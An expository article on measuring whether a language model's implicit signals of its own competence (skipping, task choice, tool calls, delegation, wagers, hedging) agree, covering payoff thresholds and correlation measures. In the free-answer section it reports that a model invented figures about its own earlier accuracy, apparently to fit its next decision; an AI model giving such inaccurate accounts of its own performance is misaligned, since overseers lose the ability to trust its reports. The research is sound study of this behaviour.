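# Do a Language Model's Implicit Signals of Competence Agree? Measuring Self-Knowledge Across Behavioural Channels

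## What it means for a model to know its own competence

Metacognition is the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and since about 2023 researchers have looked for something similar in large language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed that work in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of the term for models. Knowledge of one's own competence is a small part of metacognition and is easier to define, because it concerns only whether anything in a model's behaviour distinguishes the questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong.

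A researcher can ask a model the same question, such as 847 × 293, in four separate conversations, so that no reply influences another. The first conversation contains only the question. The second also tells the model that it may write SKIP to collect a small guaranteed reward. The third offers a choice between this question and an easier one with a smaller reward. The fourth lets the model call tools, such as a calculator, before it answers. The four set-ups follow prompts from *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark, or standard set of tests, that also has models bet points on their answers.

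Now suppose that the model gives the correct product, 248,171, without hedging when it sees only the question, and picks the multiplication over an easier task when it has the choice. But it writes SKIP when it is allowed to skip, and calls a calculator when one is available. Only the first two responses are what we would expect from a model that can do the multiplication. Perhaps the model has no settled estimate of its own ability, and each prompt triggers a different habit. More mundanely, the model may call a calculator for any multiplication, however easy, or it may have picked the harder task because the payoff was higher. The conflict is evidence about self-knowledge only to the extent that a researcher can rule out these mundane explanations, which is hard to do.

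Each of the four set-ups is a *channel*, a way of eliciting behaviour from which an observer can infer the model's estimate of its own competence. The observer infers it from an *implicit signal*, a choice or a feature of an answer that indicates self-assessed competence without the model stating it. *Verbal confidence*, by contrast, is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, the model sees the question, the answer options and its own earlier answer, then rates how likely that answer is to be correct.

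A *unified self-model* would be a single internal estimate of the model's own competence that all its channels draw on. It is a hypothesized source of the signals that nobody observes directly. If it exists, the SKIP and the calculator call both reflect the same estimate, so they should mostly mark the same questions as hard. *Cross-channel agreement* is the degree to which the channels mark the same questions as hard.

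### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided the mind into an object level, where learning and remembering happen, and a meta level, which contains a model of those activities. In *monitoring*, information from the object level updates that model. In *control*, the meta level starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level.

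A student revising for an exam judges how well she knows each item and uses that judgment to decide whether to keep studying it. Either step can go wrong. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. The students later recalled 49% of the items. This result alone does not show whether they misjudged their learning or judged it well enough and stopped studying anyway.

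Nelson and Narens treated monitoring as logically independent of control, since acting on a system doesn't by itself provide information about it, just as speaking into a telephone handset does not let you hear the other end. They also described a "spylike" mechanism that receives information about a system but cannot control it. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, applies this distinction to language models and lists the possible combinations. A model might have information about which of its answers are wrong and still answer everything, which is monitoring without control. It might withdraw most of its answers, whether right or wrong, which is control without monitoring. Or it might use monitoring to guide control and withdraw mainly the wrong answers.

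Drugs and altitude can change people's threshold for saying an answer aloud without changing how much they remember. Nelson and Narens cite experiments in which marijuana made people give more wrong answers on memory tests but left their rate of correct recall unchanged. At high altitude on Mount Everest, people gave fewer wrong answers, again with no change in correct recall.

A behavioural channel records the results of control, the process by which a model acts on its estimate of its own competence. It therefore gives only indirect evidence of monitoring, the process that produces the estimate. Two channels could draw on the same estimate and still disagree if the step from estimate to action differs between them.

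### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination, and it can be good in one respect and poor in the other. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the rate of success. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Discrimination*, which psychologists also call sensitivity or resolution, is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

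Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 130 right. The table shows two confidence signals the model might produce for those answers.

| Signal | Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| A | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| B | 30% | 130 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 0 | 70 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated: answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and those with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. But it is nearly useless for deciding which answers to check. Rechecking the 100 answers with the lower confidence would catch 40 errors, compared with about 35 for 100 answers picked at random. Signal B is terribly calibrated, with an average of about 27% when the true success rate is 65%, but it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

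The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe how to build the curve. Every answer above a chosen cut-off counts as confident, and the cut-off gives one point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the share of wrong answers that are confident, and the vertical axis shows the share of right answers that are. For signal A, a cut-off between 60% and 70% counts 54% of the right answers and 43% of the wrong ones as confident. Repeating this for every cut-off traces the curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Signal A scores about 0.55 and signal B scores 1.

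Discrimination is the more natural measure for implicit signals, because a SKIP comes with no percentage to check. In theory, AUROC is also unaffected by a general tendency towards high or low confidence. But it does depend on how well the subject performs the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who performs at chance on a two-choice task. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, so the person can't identify them through introspection. A low AUROC may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as any failure of self-knowledge.

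### From self-reports to choices

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) gives the main reason to distrust what a language model says when asked what it can do. Developers train models on a sizeable fraction of everything people have written, which includes many descriptions of doubts and hunches. They also train them to produce plausible and pleasing responses. A model can therefore write "I'm not entirely sure about this" because such sentences fit the context, even if it has made no estimate of its own ability.

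This doesn't make self-reports worthless. Nelson and Narens had a milder version of the same problem with people, and they answered it with an analogy. An early astronomer trusted the telescope to show what was there, whereas a specialist in optics studies the telescope itself, distortions included. They proposed to treat introspective reports in the second way, as behaviour to compare with performance. Researchers can do the same with verbal confidence. Even so, a stated number commits the model to nothing, while a choice has consequences under the scoring rules. (That is an advantage only if the model's behaviour responds to the scoring rules at all.)

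Researchers can't ask animals how confident they are, so their most common test of metacognition is the *opt-out* design, in which the animal can attempt a hard task for a large reward or decline it for a smaller, safer one. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) describes the two results that researchers look for. The animal should decline mainly on difficult trials, and it should do worse on trials where it can't decline than on trials it chooses to attempt. An animal that declined at random would do equally well on both. Researchers have reported evidence of this kind in dolphins, rats, rhesus monkeys and honeybees.

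*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on Arctic foxes, summarises Robert Hampton's well-known experiment with rhesus macaques. The monkeys saw a picture and had to pick it out again after a delay, but on some trials they could decline the test and take a less preferred food. Their memory worsened as the delay grew, and they declined tests at the long delays. The paper also describes a betting version by Kornell, Son and Terrace, in which the monkey chose a picture and then touched one of two icons. One icon gave a large reward if the choice was correct and nothing otherwise, and the other gave a small reward regardless. The monkeys picked the risky icon more often after correct choices than after errors. A third kind of test checks whether an animal seeks more information when it is likely to be uncertain. Tests that let a language model skip, bet or call a tool closely resemble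 these designs, and Ackerman says the animal research inspired his own tests of language models.

Watson notes that associative learning could explain many of the results in the animal research. An animal may come to avoid stimuli that have gone badly for it before, without any representation of its own confidence. A simple rule can produce much of the same behaviour. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* gives an example, roughly "if it doesn't come to mind easily, look for more information". A language model could likewise skip long questions, or questions full of symbols, because such questions tend to be hard for everyone.

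A decision to decline is also hard to interpret because it combines self-assessment with a general inclination to try or not. Watson's evolutionary simulation represents the two separately. Each simulated individual estimates its chance of success, adds a fixed bias for or against trying, and attempts the task if the result, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the sure payoff of 1. With an estimate of 0.5, no bias and a reward of 3, the expected payoff is 1.5, so the individual tries. A bias of −0.2 lowers this figure to 0.9, so the individual declines, even though its estimate of its own chances is unchanged. When task difficulty varied little from trial to trial, the simulated individuals mostly evolved a bias instead of accurate self-assessment. The counterpart of this bias in a language model is its *response policy*, a general tendency to answer, skip or call tools regardless of the question.

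### Agreement as a separate question

Most studies of models' self-knowledge compare a signal with an answer key. For example, they test whether the model skips questions it would fail, or whether its stated confidence is higher when it is right. Calibration and discrimination are both measures of this kind.

Other researchers compare what a model states with what it does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) awards 1 point for a correct answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. A model with stated confidence *c* should expect *c* − λ(1 − *c*) points from answering, so it should answer only when *c* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). If it states 70%, it should answer when an error loses 1 point (a threshold of 50%) and abstain when an error loses 4 points (a threshold of 80%). Because the calculation uses the model's stated confidence and not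 its true chance of being right, a model with badly mistaken confidence can pass if it acts on what it states.

Cross-channel agreement compares implicit signals with one another, so it requires neither an answer key nor a stated confidence. Wang asks whether the channels agree about which questions are hard for this particular model. There is reason to expect disagreement, since Nelson and Narens remarked that three kinds of judgment people make about their own memory do not correlate highly.

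Two signals of a model's competence can agree without being accurate. A model might skip every question about dates when it is allowed to, and search for the answer to every such question when it has a search tool, even though it answers them as well as any others. The two signals would agree perfectly, but they would not help an observer predict the model's errors.

Two channels can also both be accurate without agreeing. Suppose a model would get 20 of 100 questions wrong. It skips ten of those 20, and when it has tools, it calls one on the other ten. Every skip and every tool call marks a question the model would have failed, so each channel carries information about its competence. Yet the channels have no questions in common, while two random sets of ten out of 100 would share one on average. A researcher who looked only at how well each channel tracks errors would score the two equally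 and miss this lack of overlap.

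## The behavioural channels and what each one records

A skip and a calculator call happen at different moments in a task and under different incentives, so before comparing two channels, it helps to work out what a model that knew its own abilities perfectly would do in each.

Researchers have used at least seven channels. In MIRROR, Wang measures the first five channels in the table on the same questions. Ackerman measures delegation, and Cacioli measures the keep-or-withdraw choice.

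| Channel | What the researcher records | When the model commits itself |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Answer or skip | Before answering, or after working on the question |
| Difficulty selection | Hard task or easy task | Before answering |
| Tool use | Whether the model calls a tool, and which one | Before the final answer |
| Wagering | Points staked | After answering |
| Free answer | Hedges, caveats, length | While answering |
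| Delegation | Answer or hand over to a teammate | Instead of answering |
| Keep or withdraw | Whether the model stands by its answer | After answering |

When a prompt assigns points to each outcome, we can calculate the success probability at which a points-maximising model would change its choice. We write *p* for the model's own estimate of its chance of answering a question correctly. We can use the threshold to work out what a choice would imply about *p* if the model maximised points, although many models don't, as the evidence below shows.

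### Opt-out

Wang's opt-out prompt offers 3 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, or a guaranteed 1 point for writing SKIP. Answering earns 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 points on average, which beats the guaranteed point when *p* is above 0.5. For any rule that pays *R* for a right answer, deducts *L* for a wrong one and pays *S* for skipping, the model should answer when

*p* > (*L* + *S*) / (*R* + *L*).

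Other opt-out designs differ mainly in these three numbers. Ackerman tried a "Pass Game" with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and nothing for passing. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell the model it will get the same points for right and wrong answers, but 0.4 points for abstaining. A prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) deducts 100 points for an error and tells the model to maximise its expected reward.

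| Rule | Right | Wrong | Skip | Answer when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | +3 | −1 | +1 | 0.50 |
| Ackerman's Pass Game | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Double penalty, for comparison | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Zong and colleagues | +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 |
| *Honesty over Accuracy* | +1 | −100 | 0 | 0.99 |

A skip indicates that *p* is below a threshold set by the payoffs. A points-maximising model with a *p* of either 0.55 or 0.95 would answer under Wang's rule but skip under the 100-point penalty. Skip rates from different rules are therefore not comparable, and even within one rule, a skip doesn't show whether the model thought it had a 45% chance or none.

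A model's attitude to risk can also affect the decision, much like the fixed bias in Watson's simulation. When *p* is 0.6, answering under Wang's rule earns 1.4 points on average, more than the guaranteed 1 point for skipping, but a cautious model might still skip to avoid the 40% chance of losing a point.

Some researchers write the threshold into the prompt. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ and abstaining earns nothing, so answering has a positive expected score when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, exceeds τ. The rule gives the model an incentive to use *p*, but as the paper notes, it doesn't ensure that the model can estimate *p* accurately.

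Stating a threshold doesn't ensure that a model applies it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models with a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but with that line in place abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, though it had little room to rise. Without the line, abstention had plenty of room to rise but fell by 5.5 points.

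Moon also ran a version that doesn't require self-knowledge. The prompt gave the model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that this answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. So a failure to abstain at the right point doesn't necessarily come from a poor estimate of *p*. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. But Moon reports that four frontier models in earlier work by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at the stricter thresholds they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

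Zong and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between abstention and payoffs in GPT-5 mini, a much more capable model. After each abstention they asked for a best guess, which shows whether the model would have been wrong. With their standard payoffs, the model abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. When they raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, which moves the threshold from 0.70 to 0.99, the share was 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points increased the share to 78%. Since a right answer earned only one point, abstaining was then always the better choice, but the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* likewise reports that abstention barely changed across penalties from 0.1 to 100 points.

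A prompt's wording can affect how often models abstain more than its numbers do. When Moon expressed the same 0.75 threshold as penalty points, the models abstained on 24% of questions, and with two paraphrases they abstained on 35% and 10%. The abstention prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* has no payoffs, but it includes a warning that some questions may have no correct option and advice that it is better to be safe than sorry. A model might therefore abstain because it treats the question as a possible trick. Since the prompt sets no threshold, the researchers estimated one by fitting a curve that relates abstention to the model's confidence and the question's difficulty.

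When a model skips and how its reply is coded both affect what a skip records. *Honesty over Accuracy* asks for step-by-step reasoning on school maths problems before the model gives an answer or writes "I don't know", so the model can judge an attempted solution. A model that writes SKIP as its first word has only the question to judge. Moon's grader, itself a language model, counted 20% of replies to the plain threshold prompt as abstentions, but in more than a third of those the model did not declare an abstention in its first sentence. A simpler rule that looked for a declaration in the first sentence missed nearly all the abstentions of three of the four model families.

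### Difficulty selection

Wang's difficulty-selection prompt contains two questions. On Task A, labelled "harder", a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 3. On Task B, labelled "easier", a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. The model writes A or B and then answers the task it chose.

Let *h* be the model's chance on the hard question and *e* its chance on the easy one. The hard task earns 5*h* − 3(1 − *h*) = 8*h* − 3 points on average, and the easy task earns *e*. A points-maximising model picks the hard task when

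*h* > (3 + *e*) / 8.

The threshold is 0.5 if the model is certain to get the easy question right and 0.375 if it is certain to get it wrong. A model with a 45% chance on a hard question should therefore decline it when the easy question has *e* = 0.9 (a threshold of about 0.49) and accept it when the easy question has *e* = 0.4 (a threshold of 0.425). The researcher records opposite choices, even though the model's competence on the hard question is the same in both cases.

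The choice is a comparison, so using it to measure one question requires a further assumption, most obviously that all the easy questions are about equally easy. This assumption is fairly harmless for a model that follows the payoffs, because *e* can shift the threshold by at most 0.125. It matters far more if the model ignores the points. A model that always takes the question it is more likely to get right compares *h* with *e* directly, so its choice depends as much on the easy question as on the hard one.

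The labels and the order also introduce error. A model can choose based on the word "harder" without assessing either question, or it may favour option A, which is the hard task in Wang's template. A model trained to be helpful might also read the choice as an invitation to take on the harder task.

### Tool use

MIRROR's tool channel relies on what Wang calls simulated tool use. The prompt lists a calculator, a web search, an expert to consult and an option to flag the question for review. The model calls a tool by writing a line in a set format. It may use several tools or none, and is instructed to answer to the best of its ability.

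The prompt doesn't specify payoffs, so it sets no threshold for using the tool. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a tool call deducts *k* points, and using the tool gives the model a chance *q* of success. The model should then answer alone when *p*, its chance of success without the tool, is above *q* − *k*. If a call deducts 0.3 points and gives a 95% chance of success, the threshold is 0.65. If a call deducts nothing and the tool never fails, the model should use it for every question it isn't certain about, even an easy multiplication.

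The value of *q* also varies with the question. A calculator helps with multiplication but not with a question about social norms, so tool calls may reflect a question's subject more than the model's ability to answer it. Calls to the four tools also mean different things. Flagging a question for review is close to opting out, whereas a search may be routine checking. Recording only whether the model called any tool hides these differences.

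Habits from training probably also affect tool decisions. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly, and raters may like to see a model check its work. Wang raises the possibility that RLHF produces superficial deference that affects when a model uses tools. The evidence is slight and comes from a separate experiment on longer tasks. A measure based on the model's accuracy on ordinary questions correlated with its behaviour at −0.33 when no tools were available, and at −0.11 and −0.28 in two versions with tools. Only the −0.33 correlation was statistically significant, but −0.28 is hardly different from it.

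### Delegation to a teammate

Ackerman's Delegate Game provides the benchmark that the tool prompt lacks. The model first sees 50 questions with its own answers and feedback on which ones a fictional teammate got right. It then gets new questions one at a time and either answers each one or hands it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's number of right answers. The model should answer when *p* is above the teammate's accuracy, so the threshold is 0.4 if the teammate is right 40% of the time and 0.7 if the teammate is right 70% of the time.

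This calculation assumes that the teammate is equally good at every question. If the teammate struggles with the same questions as the model, delegating the hard ones gains nothing. The channel therefore depends on the model's estimate of the teammate's competence as well as its own. Nearly all the models Ackerman tested delegated more to better teammates. But some were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering.

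Ackerman computes a score to separate this bias from self-knowledge. It counts the questions the model answers itself after failing them in an earlier test, weighted by the teammate's accuracy, and subtracts the questions it delegates after getting them right in that test, weighted by the teammate's error rate. A positive score means the model is too unwilling to delegate. As Ackerman acknowledges, the score also depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so it doesn't fully separate bias from self-knowledge.

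Models also use superficial features of a question as cues. Ackerman examined features such as topic and answer type. Of those that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30% did so in the opposite direction from what the model's accuracy would justify. For example, several models delegated more of the questions that called for a number, although they did better than average on them. The teammate was meant to discourage reliance on such cues, and it seems to have helped a little. In the Pass Game, which has no teammate, decisions depended more on the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

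The model could also choose to answer without assessing its confidence, simply because it has a strong candidate answer, since answers and the code for delegating compete for the same place in its output. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model decides first and answers later. Most of the models he tried still showed some link between their uncertainty and their decisions, but it was weaker.

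### Wagering

Wang's wagering prompt asks for an answer followed by a bet of 1 to 10 points. The model gains the points if it is right and loses them if it is wrong. A ten-point scale looks more informative than a skip, but the scoring rule undoes that advantage. A bet of *w* points has an expected gain of

*wp* − *w*(1 − *p*) = *w*(2*p* − 1).

Each extra point staked raises the expected score when *p* is above 0.5 and lowers it when *p* is below 0.5, so the best bet is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. A model that maximises expected points would bet 6 only if *p* were exactly 0.5, where all bets have the same expected score. Its bet therefore gives the same information as a skip with a threshold of 0.5.

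Models may well bet 6 anyway, and such bets may reflect real differences in confidence. But the incentives don't favour intermediate bets, so a model's choice to make one comes from its sense of what such a bet means or from its attitude to risk. A different scoring rule can reward intermediate bets. For example, suppose that with a bet of *w*, a right answer scores 20*w* − *w*² and a wrong one scores −*w*². If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is 20*wp* − *w*², which is highest at *w* = 10*p*, so a model with a 70% chance of being right should bet 7.

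Wang acknowledges that the linear rule is not "strictly proper", the technical term for a rule under which reporting one's true probability is the only best strategy. The problem matters when a researcher reads bets as probabilities, as Wang does to calculate calibration. A model with a 60% chance that correctly maximises its points will bet 10, which then counts as complete certainty, and it will look badly overconfident. (The benchmark's own documentation is inconsistent here: it also describes the wager as a binary choice between high and low.)

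The model places a bet after answering, in the same reply, so it can take into account what it has just written. It may skip a question or choose between tasks before it has an answer to evaluate. This difference in timing alone could make bets disagree with skips and choices, even in a model with excellent self-knowledge.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In Cacioli's main test, the model also answers the question first. One prompt then asks it to KEEP or WITHDRAW the answer, and another asks it to BET or NO_BET that the answer is correct. The design adapts an experiment by the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith, who let people volunteer or withhold each of their answers. Cacioli's main measure is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 40 percentage points.

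Cacioli's sample items specify no payoff for any of these choices, and the bet has no stake, so each model sets its own threshold for how doubtful an answer must be to withdraw it. The choice therefore "may measure response style as much as monitoring", as Cacioli says. DeepSeek R1, for example, withdraws nearly every answer, including correct ones. The bet prompt also follows the withdrawal prompt in the same conversation, so a model that has just written WITHDRAW may decline to bet just to stay consistent. Wang avoids this by starting a new conversation for each channel.

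Another of Cacioli's tests has the model decide before it answers, and does attach payoffs. The model can answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and try for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Answering directly beats declining when *p* is above 0.25. If half credit requires a right answer and the hint would raise the chance of a right answer to *g*, answering directly beats taking the hint when *p* is above *g*/2. With a hint that gives an 80% chance, the model should answer directly whenever it has more than a 40% chance on its own. Because these thresholds are low, a model that uses accurate estimates of *p* could still answer directly almost every time.

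### Signals in the free answer

In MIRROR's last channel, the prompt contains only the question. Wang counts the hedging phrases and caveats in the response and measures its length. The model makes no choice and gets no points, so this channel has no threshold. It also involves the least strategy, because nothing suggests to the model that anyone is assessing its confidence.

However, these features vary for many other reasons. Some models are wordier than others, and a proof needs more words than a date. Length is also ambiguous, because a long response may come from a model that is struggling or from one that knows a lot about the subject. There is some support for the first reading in models that reason at length before answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* cites work by Devic and colleagues that treats the length of the reasoning as a signal of uncertainty. But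 a short answer can follow long reasoning, so this may not hold for the length of the answer itself.

Hedges can also come from conventions about how to discuss medicine or law, regardless of what the model knows. A model may invent what it says about its own ability. In the Delegate Game, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions without being asked. At different times it said it had answered 22%, 36% and 64% of the first 50 questions correctly, although the prompt had given it no feedback on its answers. Ackerman suggests that it may have adjusted the figure to suit the decision it was about to make.

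### How a channel can change performance

So far *p* has stood for the model's chance of answering a question correctly, but that chance may differ between channels. Wang tested three models, Mistral Large and two versions of Llama 3.1, with a prompt that required the same layout as the wagering prompt but replaced the bet with a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Average accuracy was 0.566 in free answers, 0.606 with this prompt and 0.707 with wagers.

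| Model | Free answer | Structured format | With wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.520 | 0.623 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.584 | 0.630 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.595 | 0.566 | 0.648 |
| Mean | 0.566 | 0.606 | 0.707 |

Wang attributes 4 percentage points of the difference to the format and 10 to the incentive of the wager. The columns don't cover the same questions, which weakens the comparison. The structured format was run on all 200 sampled questions, but the other two columns use only the 125 or so per model that already had results. With 125 questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of roughly 4 points. The smaller sample also seems unusually easy, since free-answer accuracy in the main experiment was only 0.349, 0.414 and 0.388 for the same three models. Wagers have a large advantage over free answers in all three models, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from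 the incentive. Some of it could come from scoring, since a program can find the answer more easily after the word "ANSWER" than in a paragraph of prose.

Wang calls this difference in accuracy the *MIRROR gap*. It is the absolute difference between accuracy with wagers and accuracy in free answers, calculated for each of eight subject areas and then averaged. The mean over 16 models is 0.170. The formula doesn't include the size of the bets, so a model that bet a single point on every question could have the same gap as the models Wang describes as overconfident on this basis. The fact that the gap is positive for every model also means little, because an average of absolute differences can't be negative. Llama 3.1 70B has a gap of 0.212 although its overall accuracy is only 0.087 higher with wagers, which suggests that its free answers were more accurate in some subject areas.

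Other experiments show that the wording around a question can change both the answer and the decision to answer. When models chose to answer in the Delegate Game, their answer differed from the one they gave in the earlier test nearly 30% of the time. Zong and colleagues usually asked GPT-5 mini for a confidence score along with its answer. When they dropped that request but kept the payoffs and other instructions, the share of questions it answered fell from 56% to 25%. Asking for one signal can therefore change another, which is a good reason to collect each in a separate conversation.

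Even in separate conversations, a model's performance can still change from one channel to another. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in a free answer but right when it has to place a bet. If it hedges heavily in the free answer and stakes 10 points on the bet, it has judged its chances correctly both times, but a researcher comparing the two signals would count them as a disagreement about the same question.

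## How agreement between channels is calculated

A researcher first makes a table for one model, with a row for each question and a column for each channel. In every column, a higher number must mean more confidence. An answer counts as 1 and a SKIP as 0. Choosing the harder task counts as 1, and so does answering without a tool. Bets can stay as they are, but the number of hedges is made negative.

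Scoring a channel in the wrong direction can badly distort the average correlation. Suppose all ten pairs among five channels correlate at 0.5. If the researcher scores one channel backwards, its four correlations become −0.5, and the average of the ten falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The right direction is obvious for most channels, but not for answer length.

### Rank correlations and the MCI

Bets run from 1 to 10 and hedges are a count, so comparing the raw numbers makes little sense. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two channels place the questions. In this invented example, rank 5 is the most confident.

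| Question | Bet | Hedges | Rank by bet | Rank by hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

*Spearman's correlation*, ρ, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. When no questions tie, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a question's two ranks and *n* is the number of questions. The ranks differ by 1 for B and for C, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

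*Kendall's correlation*, τ, is the number of pairs of questions that the two channels put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five questions make ten pairs, and the channels order only B and C differently, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Skipping has only two values, so most questions tie. Spearman's ρ gives tied questions the average of the ranks they would occupy. Kendall's τ-b divides by √(*uv*) instead of the total number of pairs, where *u* is the number of pairs that don't tie on one channel and *v* is the number that don't tie on the other. If both signals have only two values, ρ and τ-b are equal. Without ties, a weak Kendall correlation is typically about two-thirds of the Spearman correlation. Wang calculated agreement in MIRROR both ways and got nearly equal results, which suggests that most of the benchmark's signals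 take only a few values.

Wang's agreement score is the *Metacognitive Convergence Index*, or MCI. Five channels make ten pairs, and the MCI is the mean of their Spearman correlations:

MCI = (1/10) Σ ρ(*Sᵢ*, *Sⱼ*), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*,

where *Sᵢ* is the column of signals from channel *i*. Wang first applies min-max scaling, which subtracts a channel's lowest value and divides by its range, so that every signal runs from 0 to 1. This leaves the order of the questions unchanged and therefore can't affect ρ. It would matter only at an earlier stage, if a researcher wanted to add up hedges, caveats and length to make a single free-answer signal.

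An MCI of 1 means all five channels rank the questions in the same order. If every channel covers the same questions, the lowest possible value is −0.25 rather than −1, because five channels can't all be opposites of one another. For example, if skips and bets rank the questions in exactly opposite orders, hedges can't be the reverse of both.

The average doesn't show which pairs agree. An MCI of 0.3 could mean that all ten pairs correlate at 0.3, or that skips, task choices and bets correlate perfectly with one another while tool calls and hedges don't correlate with any other channel. We would draw very different conclusions about a unified self-model from these two cases, so researchers who publish an MCI should also publish the ten correlations.

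### Two yes-or-no signals

For two signals that each take only two values, the ordinary correlation has its own name, the *phi coefficient*, or φ. Let *a* be the number of questions the model answers in both channels, *b* the number it answers only in one, *c* the number it answers only in the other, and *d* the number it answers in neither. In the form given by Weisstein, in *Phi Coefficient*,

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

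A hypothetical model knows its exact chance of success on each of ten questions, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. It always makes the choice that earns the most points on average. One channel uses Wang's opt-out payoffs, which have a threshold of 0.5. The other uses the rule from *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), which gives 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, so its threshold is 2/3. The model answers five questions under Wang's payoffs and three under the second rule.

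| | Answers under the double penalty | Passes under the double penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers under Wang's payoffs | 3 | 2 |
| Skips under Wang's payoffs | 0 | 5 |

So φ = (3 × 5 − 2 × 0) / √(5 × 5 × 3 × 7) = 15/22.9 = 0.65. This model has a single, perfect estimate and both channels use it perfectly, so the correlation is well below 1 only because the payoffs differ.

The same thing happens whenever two channels have different answer rates. If the lower rate is *s* and the higher rate is *t*, φ can be at most

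φ_max = √(*s*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *s*))).

*Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* derives such limits on φ from the fact that no cell can have a negative count. For rates of 40% and 50%, φ can be at most 0.82. The maximum is 0.41 for rates of 10% and 40%, and 0.23 for rates of 5% and 50%. A model that rarely skips but often calls a tool will therefore show weak agreement between the two channels, regardless of how well it knows its own abilities.

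There is a similar limit on how negative φ can be. In an earlier example, a model skipped ten questions out of 100 and called a tool on ten others. The two sets share no questions, so they disagree as much as they can, yet φ is only −0.11. A researcher could easily mistake that for no relationship.

One remedy is to rescale φ so that it measures agreement as a share of the maximum the answer rates allow. *On Association Coefficients for 2×2 Tables* (Warrens, 2008) shows that φ and several related measures all become Loevinger's *H* when rescaled so that independence gives 0 and the maximum gives 1. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions in one channel, 40% in another and 7% in both. The overlap would be 4% by chance and could be at most 10%, so *H* = (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.5, whereas φ is 0.20. In the ten-question example, *H* is 1.

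But *H* can reach 1 on the evidence of a single question, if a model answers only that question in one channel and also answers it in the other. The Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which is Kendall's correlation with all ties left out, has the same weakness. Psychologists often use gamma to compare confidence with accuracy, and Fleming and Lau warn that a general tendency towards high or low confidence distorts both gamma and φ in this use.

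Comparing a graded signal with a yes-or-no signal also limits how high the correlation can be, because the yes-or-no signal splits the questions into two groups without ordering them within each group. If hedging puts the ten questions in perfect order, its Spearman correlation with perfect skipping at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.87. For a large number of questions without ties on the graded signal, the maximum is √(3*s*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the share the model answers. If the model answers only 10%, the maximum is 0.52.

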